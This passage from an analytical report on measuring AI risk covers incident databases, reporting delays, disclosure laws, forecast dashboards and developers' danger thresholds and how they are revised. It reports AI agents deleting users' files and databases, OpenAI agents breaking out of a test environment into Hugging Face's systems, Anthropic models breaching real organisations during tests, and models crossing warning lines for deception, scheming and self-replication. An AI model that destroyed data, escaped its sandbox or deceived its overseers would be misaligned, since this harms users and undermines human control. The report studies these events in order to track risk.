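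Duplicates can move the OECD monitor's count and the AI Incident Database's count in opposite directions. In July 2026, several software developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The OECD monitor combined their reports in one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The AI Incident Database has separate records for a startup founder who lost most of his home directory and an engineer who lost a production database.

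The Medicare case shows the opposite problem, that one event can be counted more than once. On 10 November, the monitor added an entry on Australia's plan for an AI regulator, announced after the June breach, and classified it as an incident because of the breach. The AI Incident Database would attach the same news to its existing record. The OECD warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries, so a scandal that leads to an inquiry, a lawsuit and a new law could be counted several times.

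Even the monitor's rate of growth is uncertain. The OECD's description of its method gives two daily averages for new incidents and hazards, about 10 and about 30. In mid-September 2026, one OECD page showed a total of about 17,629 and another showed about 17,048. The total reached 18,935 roughly eight weeks later, which implies 23 to 34 new entries a day, depending on the starting figure, and fits the higher average better. The gap of almost 600 between the September totals could come from merged entries, reclassified events or different search settings. The OECD is also reclassifying events from before November 2024 by its current method, so the counts for that period may still change.

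Neither database can fully check the other, because both rely heavily on the press. If they were independent, their overlap could be used to estimate the total number of incidents, including those both had missed. Suppose one lists 300 incidents, the other lists 200, and 120 appear in both. The second database has found 40% of the first one's incidents, so if it finds 40% of all incidents, there are 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 in total. But an incident involving a famous company's chatbot is likely to appear in both databases, while one involving a small firm's hiring software is likely to appear in neither, which makes the estimate too low. A tracker at MIT doesn't add an independent count, because it uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database.

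### Why a count is not a rate

As Booth (2026) reported in *TIME*, incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the count for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total. The database's editor attributed part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. People also used AI far more over those years.

If AI agents worked 50 million hours in one year and caused 200 recorded incidents, the rate would be 4.0 per million hours. If incidents doubled to 400 the next year while use tripled to 150 million hours, the rate would fall by about a third, to 2.7. A customer deciding whether to use an agent would want the rate, while a government planning help for victims would want the count.

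Better detection can raise an incident count even when harm falls. Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur in one year and a database records 20% of them, or 200. The next year, only 800 occur, but companies keep better logs and reporters look harder, so the database records 40%, or 320. The count rises by 60% although harm has fallen by 20%. Dividing by hours of use would not fix this, because the error is in the count itself.

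Editors' own research has the same effect. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search local coverage and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Ranking countries by number of incidents would wrongly suggest that Kosovo had become one of the most dangerous places for AI, because one editor had searched there carefully.

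Rates need a denominator suited to the harm being measured. The AI Incident Database gives the example of aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Passenger miles work because they approximate people's exposure to the danger, but no single measure does this for AI.

| Denominator | Harm it suits | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Robotaxi crashes | Some operators, including Waymo, publish their mileage |
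| Users | Psychological harm from chatbots | Companies announce totals from time to time |
| Queries | Dangerous or false answers | Occasional company announcements; the logs are private |
| Agent-hours | Deleted files and unauthorised access | Developers and their customers hold the data |
| AI news events | Media attention to incidents | The OECD charts incidents and hazards as a share of these |

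The denominators that best fit AI agents are the hardest to get. The OECD's chart uses the easiest one to collect, the total amount of AI news, and shows that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of it. That could be because AI became safer or because newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

A similar problem affects comparisons between types of harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's study of its monitor, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares are growing and others' are shrinking. As with the share of biological tools that RAND rates red, a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises.

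Agent-hours would need a careful definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. If each had worked for an hour, the attack would count as one incident in 700 agent-hours. Running extra copies of an agent on the same job would lower the rate of incidents per agent-hour, just as agents' many requests lower the rate of harmful requests, so incidents per completed job would again be a useful second figure.

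Incident counts can also mislead when comparing developers. Suppose one company has 40 recorded incidents and 800 million users, and another has 10 incidents and 100 million users. The first has four times as many incidents but half the rate, with 5 per 100 million users compared with 10. Atherton and McGregor advise against using their counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of who gets covered. They expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and reporting in English to be over-represented, so the larger company's incidents probably had a better chance of reaching the database.

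Incident counts also don't reflect severity. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page and its related records include a $6.34 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool, and an agent that removed someone from a gym's waiting list. Both count as one incident each. A monitor could weight incidents by money lost or people injured, as the refinery industry does, or publish separate counts of incidents above fixed levels of severity.

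The near misses in the database are also less informative than API's Tier 3 events, which include occasions when a safety system had to activate. Atherton and McGregor count a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually exclude one that detects its own fault and shuts down. This rule is reasonable for an archive of harm, but in a safety series it removes the events that would show how often an AI system's last safeguard was needed.

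### Reporting delay in 2026

The AI Incident Database dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A count of incidents by developer therefore could not have included the attack until at least nine days after it happened, although it was public after five. The database had a record of it by the end of the month.

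Anthropic's case took much longer to become public. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that were supposed to have fictional targets. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. If the first break-in happened that month, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later.

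Hugging Face detected the attack itself and could disclose it without waiting for OpenAI. In the other case, Anthropic ran the tests and held the records, so disclosure depended mainly on when it found the problem and decided to publish. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that incidents inside a developer's own testing may stay hidden longest.

The database records that OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal breach, but not when. The breach was entered in the database at least 44 days after it happened, because it is numbered Incident 1707 and Atherton's summer batch ended with Incident 1618 on 31 July.

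The database dates all three of Anthropic's break-ins to 30 July, the day of disclosure. Its rules prefer the date of the event but allow the date of the first public report if nobody can establish an earlier one. The choice is understandable, but it would put a break-in from April, May or June in the third quarter instead of the second. It would also make the reporting lag for these break-ins close to zero on the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page, which defines lag as the time from an incident's date to its first published report.

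Delays make the most recent period look too safe. Suppose exactly 100 incidents occur in every quarter. A database records 40 of them in the same quarter, 30 in the next, 20 in the one after that and the last 10 a quarter later. On 31 December, its figures for the year would be:

| Quarter | Incidents that occurred | Recorded by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 100 | 100 |
| April–June | 100 | 90 |
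| July–September | 100 | 70 |
| October–December | 100 | 40 |

A chart of the last column would show incidents falling by 60% in a year when the true number stayed the same. A statistician who knew that only 40% of incidents are usually recorded by then could divide the latest quarter's 40 by 0.4 to get the true 100. Insurers and epidemiologists make similar corrections. But the method works only if delays stay stable. If a new law made companies report faster, so that 60 incidents were recorded in the same quarter, the old correction would give 150, overstating the true number by half.

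Real data also have long delays. Among the first 122 incidents in Atherton's summer batch, 119 have a date, and 78 of those happened before May, including one in January 2020. The number of incidents added in a quarter therefore measures how many the editors processed and is a poor guide to how many occurred. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reported that the database added 101 incidents between August and October 2025. It added 108 in the three months to January 2026 and 148 between May and July.

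Sorting incidents by event date is better, although the counts for past periods then keep changing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* has yearly figures for 2012 to 2024, with a warning that figures for past years are still being updated. A monitor could publish the number of incidents known three, six and twelve months after each quarter ended. Readers could then compare this spring's six-month count with last spring's, which gives both periods the same time for reports to arrive.

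### What reporting laws add

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make incident counts less dependent on journalists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found that no AI incident reporting system was yet operating on a wide scale. Several have since started operating or are about to.

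California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most developed American example. As enacted, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which could include models that have not been publicly tested. The law does not require an independent audit, but these developers must publish how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

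The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't count unless it met the deception criterion. Nor would most of the scams, false court citations and deepfakes in the AI Incident Database. Official counts will therefore be far lower than the databases' totals, and the two should stay in separate series.

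Little of this will reach the public in a form that allows comparison. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the information. The summary could show whether reported incidents in California are rising, but it would not identify which developers are reporting more of them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing California's SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government has powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and that the state needs a stronger system of outside assessment.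 Both gaps limit what the law can now contribute to an indicator.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks in the RAISE Act and SB 315. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the three states define an incident differently, adding their counts would mix unlike events. Adding the counts could also include one failure of a widely used model three times, since it could be reportable in every state. A shared incident number would prevent this repeat counting.

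The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but it does not require the office to publish the reports. Separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will start later than planned, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Australia's prime minister has promised that the country's new regulator will require rapid incident reporting.

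Each new reporting requirement will probably raise the number of known incidents, and the developers with the best detection may report the most. Regulators could make the data much more useful by publishing, for each developer, the number of reports, the time from event to discovery and the time from discovery to report. The time from event to discovery measures how well a company monitors its own systems. A company that finds break-ins after three days has better control of its systems than one that takes three months, even if the faster company reports more break-ins.

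### Forecasts for events with no past count

Incident counts cannot track the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. There were no AI-caused pandemics last year or this year, so the count is flat even if the risk has changed. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard from the Forecasting Research Institute, instead uses forecasts, which it publishes weekly from leading AI models.

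AIRO covers total catastrophic risk, AI-related catastrophes, biological and cyber risks, and other AI-related harms. Each model in the group, or *ensemble*, chooses its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute points out that models can forecast many outcomes, over different periods and at different levels of severity, without getting tired, which a human panel would struggle to do every week.

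An ensemble of models reduces the effect of one model's odd judgement, and disagreement among the models gives a rough sense of uncertainty. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, because the models learned from much of the same text and may read the same articles. Adding another model will not correct a mistaken assumption they all share.

AIRO also asks for *conditional forecasts*, which estimate the risk if AI capabilities advance faster or slower than expected. These can help explain a change in the overall figure. In a simplified case with only two possible futures:

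total risk = P(fast) × risk if fast + P(slow) × risk if slow

Suppose the forecasters in the ensemble put the risk of a catastrophe at 2% if progress is fast and 0.5% if it is slow, with a 40% chance of fast progress. The total risk is 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%. If news of a stronger model leads them to raise the chance of fast progress to 60%, the total rises to 1.4%, even though they think neither scenario has become more dangerous. A fall in the 2% figure would be more informative, since it would suggest that they expect safeguards to work better under fast progress.

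The equation can also be used to check whether the ensemble's forecasts are consistent. A total of 3%, for example, would contradict those conditional forecasts. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of faster progress. If AI advances quickly, there may also be weaker regulation or more competition between companies, and these could be the cause of the higher risk.

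Checking the probabilities against events is much harder. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% (0.99¹⁰) if the first is right and 99% (0.999¹⁰) if the second is. Someone who started with equal confidence in both estimates would end such a decade only 52% confident in the lower one, so ten years of evidence would barely help decide between them.

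Updating a forecast every week does not make its accuracy quicker to test. Fifty-two weekly forecasts of the risk over the following year mostly cover the same months, so one quiet year does not provide 52 independent tests. Scoring rules can also mislead. A common rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 0 if nothing happens, so a 0.1% forecast would score better than a 1% forecast in every quiet year, even if the true risk was 1%.

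The institute's main evidence for its method is that the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench. This is good evidence that the models can weigh news and base rates, but much weaker evidence that they can distinguish a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 1,000 risk, because only questions with known answers can be scored, and almost none of those concern catastrophes.

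Forecasting attacks at several levels of severity would partly address the problem that the most damaging ones are too rare to test forecasts against. Forecasters could predict how many cyberattacks will cause $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion in damage, and the smaller losses would happen often enough to test the predictions within a few years. If the forecasters kept predicting half as many $10 million attacks as occurred, their estimates for larger attacks would also be suspect. Accurate forecasts of small attacks would still leave doubt about the largest, which may happen in different ways, and the test would need a reliable count of past attacks.

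## Baselines and thresholds: what a reading is compared with

Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 92% of trial attacks. That is a large improvement on the 60% they stopped when testing began, but worse than the 94% they stopped in the previous release. It is also below a competitor's 98%, and below the 95% that the developer once promised to require before releasing any model. All four comparisons are accurate, so a press office could report only the most favorable one.

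People who monitor AI mostly use seven reference points.

| Reference point | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First measured value | How much has changed since measurement began? | The starting level may already have been dangerous |
| Previous release | Is the new model better or worse than the one it replaces? | Small changes add up unnoticed |
| People without AI | What does the model add to what people can already do? | Ordinary tools increasingly contain AI |
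| Human experts | Could the model replace a scarce skill? | Experts differ, and they start using AI too |
| Best current practice | How much could a developer improve by copying others? | The whole industry may fall short |
| Legal minimum | Does the developer comply with the law? | The law may set no limit on the danger itself |
| Danger threshold | Is a response due now? | Someone has to estimate it, and its owner can rewrite it |

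Best practice and the law are mainly useful for judging developers' conduct. SaferAI rated 12 safety frameworks, and a company that matched the best of them on every criterion would still earn little more than half of the available marks. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, so a company can comply whether its safeguards stop 92% of attacks or 60%.

### Reference conditions and shifting baselines

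Ecologists often compare a lake with what it would be like if people had barely disturbed it. The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, makes this *reference condition* the basis for rating the ecology of lakes and rivers. For each type of water, biologists work out the expected value of an indicator from undisturbed sites, models, historical records or, failing those, expert judgement. They then calculate an *ecological quality ratio*:

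ratio = observed value ÷ reference value

If undisturbed lakes of one type have 20 species of water plant and a particular lake has 14, its ratio is 0.7. For indicators that rise with pollution, such as the amount of algae, biologists can invert the fraction so that a ratio near 1 always means close to natural and a ratio near 0 means badly damaged. Boundaries on this scale divide waters into five classes, from high to bad.

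The ratio does not depend on when monitoring began. A lake that had lost most of its plants before biologists first visited would look stable compared with its first measurement but poor compared with its reference condition.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the first of these errors in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*. He argued that each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Pauly wanted scientists to use old accounts as data. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who was annoyed in the 1920s by the bluefin tuna that kept getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark, where tuna later all but disappeared.

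AI models have no undisturbed state to use as a baseline, because developers shape them from the start. The nearest equivalent is a model without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks, commits the company to testing versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds, to estimate how much an attacker could get out of them. Comparing such a version with the released model would show how much the safeguards achieve, but the baseline would then be the worst state instead of a healthy one.

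The world before capable AI is a better baseline. Fraud and computer break-ins existed then, and people recorded some of them. Developers use this kind of baseline, but they choose different dates. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to would-be makers of known biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Those included GPT-4, so Anthropic's threshold doesn't count whatever help GPT-4 could give. That may matter little for novel weapons, which were probably beyond GPT-4, but the same date would be a poor choice for simpler misuse.

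### Novices with and without language models

The most direct way to find out what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices working in a biology laboratory to use either large language models (LLMs) or the internet alone. Models had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but such tests do not show whether a novice can use a model's advice to do laboratory work successfully. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and were very small, short or both.

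In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. With groups as equal in size as possible, those rates correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. One more success in the language-model group would have made the rates almost identical.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of language models, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The language-model group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, although chance could explain each difference.

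Both sides of this comparison are out of date. Developers have replaced the models, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a general problem in its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

The internet has changed as well, since search engines now show AI-written answers and many web pages contain AI-written text. In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices can complete a workflow with the tools of 2021. In a later trial, 15% complete it with the internet at that time and 20% with a language model. Researchers would correctly report that the model added 5 points, although the success rate had risen by 15 points since 2021, perhaps mostly because of AI. If the internet kept improving, later trials could show a smaller effect from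 the model while the danger grew.

This also means a trial that uses today's internet as its baseline cannot show whether a model has reached OpenAI's biological threshold, which has a 2021 baseline. Researchers could come closer by adding a third group that uses search engines with AI answers switched off and web pages archived before 2022. Even then, the participants might have learned some of their biology from a chatbot.

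### Small increases from an accepted model

Laboratory trials take too long to run for every release, so developers often compare a new model with an earlier one that they judged acceptable. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one below its High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Such a model might be made by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data.

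That is sensible for a single step, since retesting everything after a minor change would waste effort. But many small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer accepts any release whose risk score is no more than 15% above its predecessor's, and every release raises the score by 10%.

| Release | Risk score | Rise over previous release | Rise over the model first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
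| Model first accepted | 100 | – | – |
| 1st successor | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 4th successor | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 8th successor | 214 | 10% | 114% |

Suppose a developer's rule lets each release score up to 10% higher on risk than the one before, and the first accepted model scores 100. If the developer releases a model every four months and each scores the full 10% higher, the risk score more than doubles in under three years without breaking the rule. A second rule that no release may score more than 50% above the first accepted model would block the fifth successor, which scores 161.

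A fixed reference also makes change easier to detect. Suppose a model fails on 2.0% of 1,000 test prompts, and the failure rate rises by a tenth with each successor. The first successor would fail on 2.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The eighth would fail on 4.3%, and its gap from the first model would be about three times the standard error. A monitor that compared each model only with its predecessor might report eight times in a row that it had found no significant change.

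Anthropic has used both fixed and moving references to decide when to publish a risk analysis. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Because that reference is fixed, further progress could not remove the obligation. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This reference moves only when Anthropic publishes a new analysis, so small capability gains still add up until they trigger one. The weakness of this rule is that Anthropic itself decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

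Developers can also compare themselves with competitors. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other company's. Anthropic calls such reasoning *marginal risk analysis*. When this reasoning plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

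It is reasonable to compare a model's risk with that of other companies' models, since a safeguard prevents less harm if an attacker can easily use another product. But every company could treat the others' weakness as fixed. If one developer's safeguards stop 80% of attacks, a second may let its own rate fall from 95% to 85%, and a third can then cite both to justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic reduces this danger by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. For the same reason, a monitor should publish both a model's absolute risk and how much it adds to the risk from other models.

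### Danger thresholds and their latest readings

Unlike the other reference points, a danger threshold is supposed to lead to a decision. The table compares three schemes. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons.

| Scheme | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and GPT-6.1 Terra (October 2026) are Critical |
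| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons | CB-2: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones | Tests could no longer show that biological risk was low, but did not show that it was high (February 2026) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, several risk areas | Yellow line: a concrete scenario that could contribute to an unacceptable outcome | Red line: the unacceptable outcome | No model past a red line (July 2025) |

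OpenAI's cyber readings changed quickly. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High before announcing that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Eight weeks later, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that a second model had met it. Terra costs half as much as its predecessor. OpenAI has released it to several large groups of ChatGPT users and to outside developers, and gives copying invoices into accounting software as an example of its use.

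Releasing a Critical model does not in itself break OpenAI's rules. The framework calls for a halt to development only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. But OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so every stronger model will now get the same reading. Astra and Terra are both rated Critical, even though OpenAI recommends Astra over Terra for the most complex coding. Someone who joined the field in 2027 might think Critical is normal for a new model, much as Pauly's young scientists thought depleted fish stocks were normal.

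Anthropic's readings are uncertain for a different reason. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, but a high score does not prove that a model would help a real attacker. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity". As a precaution, it has applied the safeguards it associates with CB-1 to relevant models since May 2025. It did so because it could not rule out the danger, so the safeguards do not confirm that a model has crossed the threshold.

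The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its lines to 18 models from several developers in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed it for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. Safety scores for cyberattack fell gradually in newer models, which the green rating did not show.

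Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated this work in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers 13 newer models. They made the cyber tests more complex and found that reasoning models had become much more persuasive. The table of experiments at the front of the 2025 report gave a zone for every experiment but one. The 2026 table gives no zones, so comparing the two doesn't show whether any rating changed. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that several models had crossed a key threshold, which may be one of these lines or a different one.

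These readings are not interchangeable. Critical, CB-2 and the red line are each the top level of a scheme, but they involve different dangers and evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic also rate their own models, while the Shanghai researchers tested many companies' models with one method.

OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). A common measure would make developers easier to compare, but someone would still have to establish the level of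 perplexity at which a model becomes dangerous. The limits could also rise as human abilities improve, and some of that improvement may come from AI.

### How thresholds move

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels from its framework, explaining that it had not used them in practice. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. A series of its ratings that began in 2024 would therefore lose the persuasion category and contain some "medium" readings with no later equivalent.

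OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. The company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, two weeks before rating Astra Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Help Net Security was still using the April 2025 definition in late October.

People can read a threshold in two ways even when its text hasn't changed. When GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High for cybersecurity, safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to add the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026). In the framework's table of thresholds, the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the column that describes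 the risk, but the column of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, since the safeguards exist to address the risk listed beside them, but the critics' reading is closer to the wording of the requirement.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Version 2.2 (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

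Anthropic gives several reasons. The thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected, which weakened its case to others for joint action. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and it cites RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

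The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Anthropic's reasons for the change are strongest where a safeguard does not yet exist, because a promise nobody can keep gives no protection. They are weaker where test results are ambiguous, because a company can still commit in advance to treating a model as dangerous when tests cannot settle the question, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise depends on what its competitors are doing, so a model's reading alone no longer determines the response.

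Anthropic then reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 on May 26, three months after version 3.0. It said the change was meant to track the threat more closely.

| Part of the threshold | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Wording in version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
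| How much help | Significant help | Enough to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new threshold requires more help from the model but covers less harmful weapons. A model that greatly helps an expert team design something far worse than COVID-19, without replacing the team's leading specialist, would cross the old threshold but not the new one. A model that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. A reading of "not crossed" from March therefore doesn't show that the same model is below the threshold used in July.

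Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research several times. On February 10, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but said that such judgments were becoming difficult to make with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, which can grow more slowly than researchers' productivity.

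Under version 3.4, one way to reach the threshold is for progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Suppose progress averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, the expected rate without AI is also 10, and the fastest sustained rate was 14. The February threshold would be 20 points a year and the July threshold 28, so a year with 24 points would cross only the February threshold.

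The revision also clarifies that Anthropic does not consider the threshold crossed if AI doubles the speed of research but other obstacles keep overall progress constant, a case the earlier wording left open. This fits the company's aim of detecting runaway improvement, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But someone measuring how much AI contributes to research would need to count the same case as a doubling. The difference matters in practice because METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice the earlier rate.

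### What a monitor has to archive

To interpret an old threshold, a monitor needs a dated copy of the whole document that set it, including footnotes and table layout. Anthropic's 2023 reference date is in a footnote, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depends on which table column a phrase is in. Anthropic currently lists earlier versions of its policy online, but it commits only to keeping the current version on its website. *Silent Revision* found that developers' change summaries omit many changes, so they can't replace full copies.

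A baseline such as "the best AI models as of 2023" will be of little use once nobody can run those models, so a monitor should store their answers to the relevant tests and, where licences allow, the models themselves. If the baseline is the tools available in 2021, the monitor could record which search engines, databases and software a test group may use.

When a threshold is written in words, a monitor also needs a record of how the company applied it. OpenAI sets *indicative thresholds*, test scores which suggest that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence, so the same score could lead to different verdicts. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often, and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. A monitor would have to archive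 the scores, the cut-offs and the reasons for each verdict, or at least note which of these the company withheld.

Each entry should record how certain the verdict was, with separate readings for "ruled out", "cannot rule out", "treated as crossed for safety" and "crossed". OpenAI's assessment of Astra moved from "cannot rule out" to "crossed" within weeks, and a yes-or-no record would have lost the earlier warning. Each entry should also include the response that the threshold required at the time, who could waive that response and whether it depended on competitors.

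With these records, a monitor can judge the same evidence under both the old and the new wording. For a model tested in July 2026, it might report that CB-2 was "crossed" under version 3.0 and "not crossed" under version 3.4, and readers would know that the verdicts differed because the wording had changed. If the company had published only its verdict under the new wording, the monitor would have to record the result under version 3.0 as "unknown".

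## Keeping a series comparable when models and tests are replaced

A dated copy of a threshold lets a monitor judge old and new results by the same standard, but the results may still come from different models and tests. Price statisticians have this problem whenever a shop replaces a product, as do examination boards whenever they write a new exam. Both have methods for linking old and new results, which AI researchers have begun to adapt.

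### What the series follows

A series can follow one named model, a family of models, a developer's strongest release, the worst model on the market, or all models weighted by use. In an invented market, Alder sells a flagship model and a cheaper "Mini", Birch sells one model, and Cedar enters in the second year. All the failure rates come from the same test.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Share of use, year 1 | Share of use, year 2 |
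|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| Alder 2 | 2% | – | 20% |
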